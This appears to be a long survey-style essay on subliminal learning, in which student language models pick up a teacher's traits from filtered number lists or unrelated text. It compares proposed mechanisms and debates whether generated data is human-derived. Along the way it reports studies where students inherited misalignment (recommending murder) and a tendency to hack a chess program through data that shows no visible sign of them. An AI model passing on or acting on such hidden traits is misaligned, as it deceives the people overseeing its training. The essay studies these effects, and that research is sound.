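Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a compact version of the reasoning. Let J be the table of how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. Since the two models started out identical, their outputs now differ by about JΔ. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

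η · JᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The inner product of this step with Δ is η times the sum of the squares of the entries in JΔ. A sum of squares can't be negative.

A model with two weights is enough to see it happen. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. The teacher's weights shift by (1, 1), and the student trains on the single input (1, 0.2). On that input, the teacher's output exceeds the student's by

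1 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2.

To close the gap, training changes each of the student's weights in proportion to the gap and to the corresponding input, so the step is

η · 1.2 · (1, 0.2) = η · (1.2, 0.24).

Its inner product with the teacher's shift is 1.2η + 0.24η = 1.44η, which is positive and matches the general formula, η times the square of the gap.

Suppose the teacher's shift came from one training step on a question about owls, whose input is (1, 1). The student trained only on (1, 0.2), which can represent a request for numbers, but its answer to the owl question has also risen, by 1.44η. Cloud and colleagues explain that the theorem guarantees this effect only as measured by the loss that the teacher was trained to reduce.

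The theorem covers what the teacher was trained to do, but not everything else that changed along the way. If the training input is (1, −0.2) instead, the gap is 0.8, the step is η(0.8, −0.16) and the inner product is 0.64η, so the student's answer about owls still moves in the same direction as the teacher's. But on another question, with input (0, 1), the teacher's answer went up by 1, while the student's goes down by 0.16η. If the training input is (1, −1), the teacher's output doesn't change, so the student learns nothing from it.

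The same example shows what goes wrong when the student and teacher start from different weights. If the student's first weight starts 3 higher than the teacher's original one, its output on the input (1, 0.2) is 1.8 above the teacher's. Training lowers that output with a step of η(−1.8, −0.36). The inner product of this step with the teacher's shift is −2.16η, so the student moves against the shift. The student is still imitating the teacher correctly, but the initial difference between them affects the step more than the teacher's recent change does.

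In a linear model, enough data overcomes this problem. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that a linear student that starts from zero recovers the teacher's weights exactly if it has at least as many training examples as weights. In the example, two suitable inputs would be enough. The paper also extends the result to networks made of several linear layers. A language model isn't linear and has billions of weights, so 10,000 lists of numbers leave most of its behaviour undetermined, and the student's starting point matters a great deal.

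The theorem falls well short of explaining the owl result. It covers a single training step, whereas fine-tuning takes many. As Cloud and colleagues acknowledge, it also assumes that the student matches the teacher's output probabilities directly, while their language models trained on sampled and filtered text. And in the main experiment, the teacher's preference for owls came from a prompt, so its weights had not changed.

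A reader of the forum post also objected that the theorem allows the student's step to be almost at right angles to the teacher's change, which is what one would have guessed for owls and lists of numbers. One of the study's authors replied that ruling out half of the possible directions is still informative. Before seeing the theorem, one might expect a student that imitates its teacher on some inputs to drift away from it on others, and two leading chatbots, asked about such a case, both said this could happen. But the author said they would not have predicted the experimental results from the theorem alone.

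### Digits learned from noise

The theorem applies more directly to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The idea goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which trained a student network to match a teacher's probabilities on images of every digit except 3. After a correction for the student's overall tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test, though it had trained on none. It could learn about 3s from the teacher's probabilities because they reflect how much a particular 2 or 8 looks like a 3.

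Cloud and colleagues removed those clues. Their network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns from real digits and trains only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights, receives images of pure noise and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs. It learns to recognise digits even though nobody shows it a digit or trains its digit outputs. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports 100 runs of this experiment with three extra outputs. The student's accuracy averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

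Kitkana and Arora also checked whether the theorem's reasoning still holds after the first step. At each step, they compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would improve its digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Over hundreds of steps, this slight agreement accounted for nearly everything the student learned about digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from every step, the student's accuracy fell to 10.1%, though it still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

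### What happens to the compression argument

These results are consistent with the data processing inequality, which implies that a student can't learn more about its teacher from the numbers than the numbers contain. The numbers can hold far more information than the instruction to love cats. A list of ten numbers between 0 and 999 can hold about 100 bits, so 10,000 such lists can hold about a million. The instruction is 24 words long, or roughly 100 bits at the rate at which Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia.

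In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove that, with unlimited unfiltered data and under mild conditions, no other system prompt fits the teacher's output as well as the one that produced it. In principle, one could therefore recover the prompt from the numbers by trying every possible text and keeping the one under which the model predicts them best. Because there are far too many texts to try, they instead trained a string of artificial tokens that made the model predict the numbers well. They then prompted the same model to put this string into words, and built up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping whichever sentences improved the predictions.

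Hu and colleagues tried to recover the prompts behind number lists from Qwen teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An older method of the same kind succeeded in 17, and seven other search methods never did. The trait can therefore be detected with the right model, even though Cloud and colleagues' searches failed. The teacher's original prompt, a few sentences about loving an animal, also helped Qwen compress new lists, shortening their encoding by about a fifth compared with its default prompt.

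A text can pass on more than the human content one can find in it. A list of three-digit numbers has about as little human content as a text can have, yet a student model trained on it can still come to recommend murder. The list also contains information about the state of the model that generated it. The inequality allows for this, and subliminal learning shows that such information can change how a student behaves, including its apparent values.

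Someone who holds the strict version of the claim could reply that a researcher wrote the sentence about owls, so the student did receive something from a person, if indirectly. That reply is fair for the owls but weaker for the misaligned teacher, because nobody asked for its hostility, which was a side effect of training on insecure code. The hostility presumably still drew on the villains in the teacher's pretraining text.

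Usable information, which depends on what a particular reader can extract, is a better measure here than Shannon information. The numbers contain practically no usable information about owls for a person, a classifier, or even a copy of the teacher that sees them only in its prompt. Training a copy of the teacher on the numbers extracts a good deal, and the shared weights make this possible.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, found a similar gap in the digit network. The student reached 54.3% accuracy when the teacher was trained with a moderate learning rate. A much higher rate moved the teacher's weights far from the shared start, and the student's accuracy fell to 10.4%, although the teacher still recognised 94.8% of digits. The teacher's extra outputs contained nearly as much information about digit identity as before (1.79 bits, compared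 with 1.84), but the student could no longer use it. Noise images have no correct digit, so this information was presumably measured on real digits and the figures don't directly describe the student's training data.

*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, November 2026) reports a preliminary result that involved no teacher model. Long and Paulo had a computer generate lists of numbers between 0 and 999, each drawn with equal probability. They estimated how much training on each number would raise or lower a small Llama model's tendency to name the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained the model on the lists but ignored the 27% of numbers estimated to lower that tendency most. The share of answers naming the elephant rose from 17% to 80%. Ignoring a random 27% made almost no difference.

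Before selection, the numbers contained no information about people, elephants or any model. The information about elephants came entirely from the choice of which numbers to ignore, which can add up to 0.84 bits per number. A person could study the selected numbers for a long time without finding any sign of elephants. The numbers that worked also differed between models, and even between versions of the same model trained from different random seeds.

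### Human concepts in the hidden traits

There is a good argument that these results still depend on human concepts. People write about owls, trees and murder, and the language models had learned these concepts from human text before anyone fine-tuned them on numbers. The numbers only changed how readily the student brought one of them up. On this view, the hidden signal selects among human priors, much as a short prompt does. This fits Cloud and colleagues' guess that a teacher probably couldn't pass on a password of arbitrary length, which the student would have to learn from scratch.

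In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested preferences for 16 animals and found that a preference passed on only if adding a single vector to the model's internal activations could produce it. In Qwen, no vector produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and the student models didn't acquire those preferences. A trait that the shared model represents only weakly doesn't seem to pass on. Being a human concept isn't enough for a trait to pass on, since Cloud and colleagues couldn't transmit the desire for wealth.

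The digit network is an exception to the idea that hidden signals only select among concepts the student already has. Its student started from random weights, so it had no concept of a 7. The ten categories came from the people who labelled the teacher's training images, and they reached the student through noise. So human concepts can pass through data in which no human could find them, at least in a very small network. This somewhat supports the view that generated data is indirectly human, but it also means that the human part may not be in the data's meaning at all.

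The list of traits shown to pass from teacher to student also depends on how researchers test, because they must choose and name a trait before they can look for it. Blank and colleagues pushed a teacher's activations in random directions that matched no concept they could name. Students trained on the output learned to imitate the push but showed no recognisable new trait. Asking about favourite animals would not reveal such a change, and nobody yet knows what to ask instead.

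## Why hidden transmission occurs and how far it reaches

Lists of numbers can pass on a preference for owls only if something inside the model connects owls with numbers. This connection must work in both directions, so that favouring owls changes the numbers a teacher model writes, and training on those numbers makes a student model more likely to name owls. The hidden signal would be human content if the connection came from human writing, but not if it is an accident of one model's weights.

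### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), looked for the connection in the model's vocabulary. A model's last layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, and the model scores every possible next token by taking the inner product of that list with the token's own list. There are tens of thousands of tokens, too many for their lists all to be at right angles to one another, so raising one token's score also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled.

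An example with lists of two numbers shows the effect. Suppose "owl" has the list (1, 0) and "087" has (0.6, 0.8). An instruction to love owls adds (1, 0) to the last layer's output, which raises the score of "owl" by 1 and the score of "087" by 0.6. The teacher then writes "087" slightly more often. Training a student to do the same adds (0.6, 0.8) to its output, which raises the score of "087" by 1 and the score of "owl" by 0.6.

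To find real cases, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love owls, asked for its favourite animal and checked which numbers had the highest probability of being the answer. One was 087. When they told the model to love the number 087 instead, "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to one of the five most likely answers. Telling it to love the number 23 raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually common in the lists written by a teacher that loved that animal.

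Entangled tokens can't be the whole explanation. When Zur and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 nano from writing any token with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% but was still about 28%. Nief and colleagues got the strongest transfer for cats from a teacher that always wrote its most likely token, so transfer doesn't require the teacher to write unlikely numbers. Blank and colleagues report that a group led by Simon Schrodi still found transfer after restricting training to tokens that were not entangled with the trait.

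### Divergence tokens

Schrodi's group traced most of the signal to a few positions in the lists. Teachers with different animal preferences usually predict the same next token, but at these positions they predict different ones, called divergence tokens. When the researchers excluded these tokens from the student's training loss, the effect mostly disappeared.

Many digits together can identify a teacher's trait, even if each one provides little evidence. Suppose that at certain positions, a teacher that loves cats gives a particular digit a probability of 0.5, while all other teachers give it 0.4. Each position contributes only about 0.03 bits of evidence on average, but a thousand contribute about 29 bits, enough in principle to pick one trait out of hundreds of millions.

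Divergence tokens explain where the signal is but, as Blank and colleagues point out, they don't explain how the digits turn into a preference. A student could match its teacher at every one of these tokens by learning the digits alone, without coming to favour any animal.

### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues have the most complete answer to that question. A steering vector is a direction that shifts a model's behaviour towards a trait when someone adds it to the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. They calculated one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

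v_teacher = average of (activations with the cat prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

v_student = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before fine-tuning)

Both averages run over requests for numbers. If fine-tuning makes the student imitate the effect of the cat prompt, the two vectors should point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 in students of a neutral teacher.

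The researchers then intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they left the teacher's cat prompt in place but removed v_teacher from its activations while it wrote, students trained on those lists showed almost none of the usual preference. A teacher given v_teacher instead of the cat prompt did pass the preference on. Adding v_student to the original model gave it the preference without any fine-tuning. Resetting the trained student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the preference.

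This explains how training on meaningless data can change a student model's answers. Adding the cat vector to a model changes its answers about animals and also the digits it writes, in ways that have nothing to do with cats. Filtering removes any mention of cats but leaves the changed digits. The student can reproduce those digits by learning the vector, which also changes its answers about animals.

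It also explains why some preferences, such as one for giraffes, don't pass on in Qwen. The student learns the teacher's vector, but that vector doesn't make the model favour giraffes. Students also learned the vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, but their style didn't change, and those vectors had little effect on how the teacher wrote either. Other traits take longer to pass on. Students came to favour peacocks after ten passes over the data but not after two.

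Zhao and Zhong (2026) independently compare these accounts in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. They told each teacher to favour one of 30 colours, 30 cities, 30 animals or 30 trees. They then trained a student on each teacher's numbers and measured how its probabilities changed for all 30 options in that category. Adding the teacher's shift in activations to an untrained student predicted these changes fairly well, with correlations from 0.35 for trees to 0.80 for colours. Two measures based on entangled numbers did much worse, with a best correlation of 0.28.

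A single vector doesn't explain all hidden transmission. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) compared students of a teacher prompted to favour cats with students of a teacher steered by an added cat vector. The steered teacher's students developed a close copy of the vector at the layer where the researchers had added it. The prompted teacher's students showed no such copy, even though they favoured cats at least about as strongly.

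Different measurements may partly explain the disagreement, because Hadley and Gultepe calculated their vector from requests to talk about cats, while Blank and colleagues used the teacher's own prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers. That failed too, which is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' account.

### Learned associations or accidents

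None of this shows whether the link between cats and digits comes from human writing. A model that favours cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Or the link might be an accidental overlap in the weights, unrelated to anything people wrote.

Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights of two models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the same noisy copy of each model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken the associations a model learned from text and add accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise could also make a student easier to change in general, so the experiment doesn't prove that the links are accidental. But the result is consistent with that explanation, as is the fact that Cloud and colleagues found no trace of owls in the numbers.

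Accidental links would also explain why the teacher and student normally need the same starting weights. A student can connect the numbers to cats only if its weights contain the same accidental links as its teacher's. On this account, the teacher transmits the human concept of a cat through a non-human code.

### The dispute over LoRA

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights W₀, the result is

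W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The number r is the rank, and α adjusts the size of the addition. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, while a rank-8 addition to it has 64,000.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaks at a middle rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but one for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Transfer also depended on whether the student had the same system prompt in training and testing. The table shows how often students of a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% of the time for the original model.

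| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The prompts differ only in which model and company they name. A student trained as "ChatGPT" at LoRA rank 8 mentioned wolves almost every time when the prompt used that name, and almost never when it used "Qwen". In tests with cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues found that applying the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect, while applying it everywhere except that word produced hardly any. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

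Blank and colleagues also found no effect in any of three models under full fine-tuning. They found none with plain gradient descent either, which uses one step size for every weight, whereas the usual method, Adam, adjusts the step for each weight separately. In their analysis, a few weights with very large gradients dominate plain gradient descent and drown out the teacher's weak signal.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer under the conditions where it was expected to fail. Animal preferences transferred in Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million parameters, under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. This required a much higher learning rate (the size of the training steps) than Adam did.

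The set-ups differ in several ways that could explain this. Pythia-160M is more than forty times smaller than the Qwen model and has had no chat training. Its teachers acquired their preferences through fine-tuning, while the teachers in the other two studies mostly got theirs from a prompt. Tang and colleagues also measured the probability of the animal's name directly, while the other studies counted how often it appeared in sampled answers. Some of Tang and colleagues' students trained for so long that their general language ability suffered.

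Another group's experiments, described on an online forum, suggest that the results depend on learning rate, data and measurement. The group used the same Qwen model as Nief and colleagues but tuned the learning rate for each rank. With 10,000 lists of numbers, the low ranks now transferred a preference for cats, while rank 256 and full fine-tuning still failed. With 250,000 lists, every rank transferred the preference, and full fine-tuning came close as the number of lists grew to a million.

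Training 40 times on the same 10,000 lists helped the high ranks less than training twice on 25,800 different lists. This would be expected if divergence tokens carry the signal, because repetition adds no new ones. The lists that Blank and colleagues released were also less varied than they should have been, because they all came from a single random seed. Liu and Han found a very similar mistake in models trained on their own text.

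In one run with full fine-tuning, the probability of "cat" rose from the start, but no sampled answer mentioned cats for about a thousand steps. The sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens, so the change didn't appear in the answers until it was large. Counting answers, as Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues did, can therefore miss a weak trait that Tang and colleagues' method would detect.

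So transfer doesn't require LoRA, and calling it an "artefact" is too strong. But it is fragile. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe, using prompted teachers, got Llama 3.1 students to name the target animal nearly every time. Whether plain gradient descent produces transfer in larger models is still disputed, since Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the result with settings that had worked for another group.

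Data can carry a trait even when training on it fails to transfer that trait to a student model. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's trait from lists that had not passed it to the student. They then trained only the student's embedding table, which converts each token into numbers as the model reads it. This brought out preferences even in models that had shown no sign of subliminal learning under the standard method.

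### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between models with different origins. Tang and colleagues tested this more closely with families of small models that differ in one respect at a time. They trained thousands of students and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no added preference. The table gives the share of students that assigned the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

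| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

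These results show that shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary. Among Pythia models that differ in both starting weights and data order, 19% of students scored above every control, while chance would rarely put more than about 2% there. But the gains are small, and the medians leave out all the students that failed. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after the long training that damaged language ability.

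Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal lies in how often each number appears. They took the first number from each of a biased teacher's 10,000 answers and counted how often each number occurred. They then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies had shuffled the numbers of larger chat models and found that most of the effect disappeared, so how the signal is stored seems to vary between models.

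A small amount of transfer occurs between models with different starting weights. If two such models both connect dogs with certain numbers, the link can't be an accident of one set of weights. It might come from human text that both models learned from, or from tendencies that all such networks share, but nobody has tested which. The small part of the signal that passes between unrelated models could be the part with the most human content.

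In other experiments, Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary documents and learn from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some much larger, including pairs that combined Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. But these probabilities can include one for the animal's name even when the text never mentions it. In a related test, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M once the researchers left animal names out of the training loss.

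Two tests that used only the text written by larger models gave null results. Blank and colleagues tested whether trait vectors from OLMo-3-7B would help it predict Qwen's numbers, and they made its predictions worse. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on its answers to unrelated requests. Nemotron counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control. It reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly, so it could learn the task. These results suggest that text unrelated to a trait usually carries very little of it from one model to a quite different one. They are consistent with the table, where typical gains of a point or two took thousands of students to detect.

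Transfer between models is easier when the data consists of ordinary language. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, used existing pairs of better and worse answers instead of having a teacher write anything. Their method selects the pairs that agree with a hidden instruction. For a request q, a better answer a, a worse answer b and an instruction s, the score is

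log [p(a|q, s) / p(b|q, s)] − log [p(a|q) / p(b|q)].

Suppose the scoring model gives answer a twice the probability of answer b without the instruction and eight times the probability with it. The ratio rises fourfold, so the score is log₂ 4, or two bits. Training a student on only the highest-scoring pairs teaches it the behaviour in the instruction, such as replying in Spanish, though it never receives the instruction. Hu and colleagues used the method to select data that made models sycophantic or misaligned, and report that the effects also occur in models other than the scoring model.

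The likely reason is that these answers have meaning. If an instruction to flatter users makes one model favour slightly warmer answers, other models trained on human writing will probably associate warmth with flattery too. A reader might not notice the tendency in any single pair, but it relies on associations that many models share. This hidden signal is much closer to ordinary human content than the owl numbers.

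### Skills without a human source

An animal preference is a slight change to something the student already knows. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether hidden signals could also carry a skill. Their letter-counting teacher answered 11,000 everyday requests, and they removed anything to do with letters or spelling. After a student from the same Qwen model trained on those answers, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In a slightly different set-up, accuracy rose to 44.1%, while students of an untrained teacher stayed at 26.6%.

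The best system prompt instruction tested raised accuracy only to 29.8%. A steering vector trained directly on the task reached 48.8%, but it got no answers right for counts above ten, which were outside its training examples. The student got 11.1% of those right, so more than a single vector had passed from teacher to student.

In another experiment, the skill had no human source. Dubiński and colleagues created a small neural network with 420 random weights, which turns four numbers into four others. They trained a teacher on 50,000 examples until its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. The teacher then continued word lists and answered everyday requests, with all digits removed from its text. A student trained on this text made predictions that explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula.

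This result required a stronger training signal than text alone. The student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely tokens at each position. When the student trained only on the teacher's text, it learned to answer with four numbers but not which ones. Developers use such probabilities in distillation, as NVIDIA did for its smaller Nemotron model.

Lists of numbers also carried a tendency to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to hack a chess program that it couldn't beat fairly, then trained students on the teacher's numbers and probabilities. The students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another set of students partly learned to reply in French when a request contained a woman's name, but never did so when it contained a man's.

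### Neighbouring traits and pictures

The student often learns a slightly different trait from the teacher's. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, a teacher told to favour emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's own. The gains were concentrated among similar colours, related animals and cities in the same region in all five models tested. Nief and colleagues had also noticed that students of teachers that favoured wolves often chose the wolverine, and students of teachers that favoured dragonflies often chose bees.

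These groupings are recognisably human, although the numbers that transmit them are not. The student has already learned concepts of colours and animals from human writing, and the signal seems to move it towards a group of related ones. This supports the view that hidden signals mostly select among human concepts, at least when the trait is a simple preference.

The same map also affects pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model that processes both text and images. They trained students on number lists alone, then measured how the students represented unrelated photographs. In 53 of 56 students, these representations had moved slightly towards pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. When an image generator used a student whose teacher favoured cats to interpret its prompts, the request "My favorite cute creature" produced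 cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Preferences for colours and artistic styles had almost no effect on the generated images.

Amjith and colleagues also trained students of teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of teachers that loved cats (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). For cats, the numbers transmitted the subject without the attitude. For the colour crimson, text did transmit the attitude. Students of a teacher that hated crimson named it as their favourite colour in 3% of answers, against 65% for students of a teacher that loved it. Experiments that test only teachers with a positive preference can't show whether the attitude was transmitted or only the subject, so they are weak evidence that values pass through hidden signals.

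### The difference from a shared start

In most of these experiments, the teacher and student start as the same model, and the teacher then changes. The difference between them excludes everything they still share, including nearly all the human concepts and values from pretraining. Training the student on the teacher's output passes on part of this difference, whatever caused it. The cause can be a sentence a person wrote about cats or a random network that corresponds to nothing anyone has written.

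Subliminal learning therefore gives no general support to the view that generated data is indirectly human. Hidden signals can carry something human, such as a preference for a particular animal, or equally the peculiarities of the model that generated the data.

How much this matters in practice depends on which model writes the data. *K2-Horizon* pretrained its models on text from Qwen and GPT-OSS. Those generators come from other developers and have different weights, so hidden signals should be weak, and the models should learn mostly from the visible content of the text. The risk is greater when a developer uses an old version of a model to write training data for a new version built on the same base model. The new version could pick up a habit that the old one acquired in fine-tuning, even if every document reads like ordinary human prose. Nobody has measured how often this happens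 with the large and varied datasets that commercial developers use.

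## When generated data stops counting as human-derived

A list of numbers can pass on a preference for cats, which is a human concept, through a link that probably has nothing to do with human writing. A solution that a computer has checked can do the reverse, and set out in ordinary English a result that no person ever reached. To decide whether such data is still human, one first has to say what would count. There are four candidates:

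- Ancestry: some human text lies in the causal history of the data.
- Content: the data still carries information about human writing.
- Dependence: a student trained on the data would have learned something else if the human corpus had been different.
- Behaviour: the student generalises as people do, or as models trained on people do.

### Ancestry and content

Generated data never stops counting as human-derived if the test is ancestry. Suppose one model learns from people, a second learns from the first, and so on for a thousand rounds. The human corpus is still in the last model's causal history, even if nothing anyone wrote has survived. The models in Byrnes's sealed box would still pass after thousands of years. So would a file of random digits, since a person wrote the program that drew them. Anyone who argues that generated data is human-derived because every model learned from people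 is relying on ancestry. The point is true, and it may matter for credit or payment, but we can't use it to predict what the next model will learn.

Content declines, as the earlier example of the miscopied yes-or-no answers showed, so it could in principle mark a boundary. But a model can learn almost nothing about human writing from a text that is full of information about it. Suppose a program replaces every page in a library with its hash, a string of 64 characters calculated from the page's text. Anyone with a copy of a page could check it against the list, so each string carries up to 256 bits about what somebody wrote. A model trained on the list would learn nothing about writing. Finzi and colleagues use hashes and randomly generated keys as examples of data that contain plenty of information but almost nothing to learn.

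The measure also goes wrong in the other direction, since it gives almost no weight to the norms that practically everyone shares.

### Dependence

Dependence is about what would have happened otherwise. Let s(h) be some measurement of the student when the human corpus is h, such as how often it advises keeping a promise. If the corpus had been h′ instead, the student's dependence on that change is

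D = | average s(h′) − average s(h) |,

where both averages run over several training runs with different random seeds. The difference only means something if it is larger than the one between two groups of runs on the same corpus, because changing a single comma also changes the course of training a little.

This criterion gives sensible results where content doesn't. If people had written different books, every hash in the list would change, but the student would learn nothing either way, so D is zero. If people had generally thought that promises didn't bind anyone, a student trained on generated stories would presumably think so too, so D is large even though the norm accounts for few bits. The criterion can also distinguish between parts of one text. In a worked solution, 17 × 23 would be 391 whatever people had written, but the habit of ending with "let's check this" would probably be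 different.

Like mutual information, this criterion is satisfied even by a generator that reverses every human opinion. Number lists satisfy it too, because a different human corpus would have changed the teacher's weights and therefore the digits linked to owls. Yet no one would say that a student trained on those digits had learned from people. A stricter version of the criterion therefore requires that when people's writing shifts on some point, the student shifts in the same direction.

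The larger problem is cost, because testing a different human corpus requires a new pretraining run, and nobody repeats the pretraining of a leading model just to see what would have changed. Varying only the fine-tuning text is much cheaper, and Guo and colleagues did this in their study of cultural evolution. Their chains ended with similar scores whether they started from human or artificial text. But both chains shared a base model, so the result doesn't show how much they depended on the human corpus behind it.

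### Human-like behaviour and a shared world

Behaviour is the easiest criterion to test and the closest to what users care about. Someone who asks a model to clear an inbox may not mind where it learned to leave important messages alone. But human-like behaviour is weak evidence of a human source, because it can have other causes. The networks that arrived at monotone quantifiers, for example, did so without any human text.

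The most ambitious rival explanation is that people and models resemble each other because they deal with the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main test used Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision model turned each image into a vector, and a language model turned each caption into one. For each image-caption pair, they listed the ten pairs with the nearest image vectors and the ten with the nearest caption vectors, then counted how many pairs were on both lists. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with the vision models.

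The proposed reason is that a photograph and a caption are both records of the same events, so a model that predicts either well enough has to infer those events. In the clearest example, models that learned only which colours tend to occur together, some from text and some from images, arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them. If this holds generally, a student could learn that orange lies between red and yellow from any sufficiently rich record of the world, so knowing this would not show that it had learned from people.

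Values are much harder to explain this way. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey a concept like "I believe in the freedom of speech", but don't claim to have an answer. They also point out that researchers often try to build systems that imitate people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The images also reflect human influence. People took the photographs, picked them for encyclopedia articles and wrote the captions, so two models might agree partly because both learned what people think is worth recording.

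The evidence for convergence is also weaker than the hypothesis suggests. The agreement between text and images reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity measures rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real similarity between them. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two models with 12 layers each offer 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of images and captions to measure how high the scores went by chance, then corrected for it. After the correction, measures of the overall arrangement lost most of their upward trend, but the overlap between neighbours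 survived. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for picking the best layers can itself remove the trend, so convergence of the overall arrangement remains an open question.

The remaining overlap between image and text models may be quite coarse. In a collection of about a thousand items, a car's nearest neighbours may be the only other vehicles there. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap between an image model's nearest neighbours and a text model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the image model's nearest neighbour for a car might be one in the same pose, and the text model's might be one of the same make. The remaining overlap is still hundreds of times what chance would produce. But agreement between two models trained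 on the same kind of data held up as the collection grew. Among recent language models, better ones no longer matched image models more closely.

Some of the similarity between models doesn't depend on a shared world. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of the models' internal representations was 0.875 in the layers that take in the problem and 0.274 in the later layers that lead to the answer. In a separate comparison, untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so architecture alone can apparently make models look similar.

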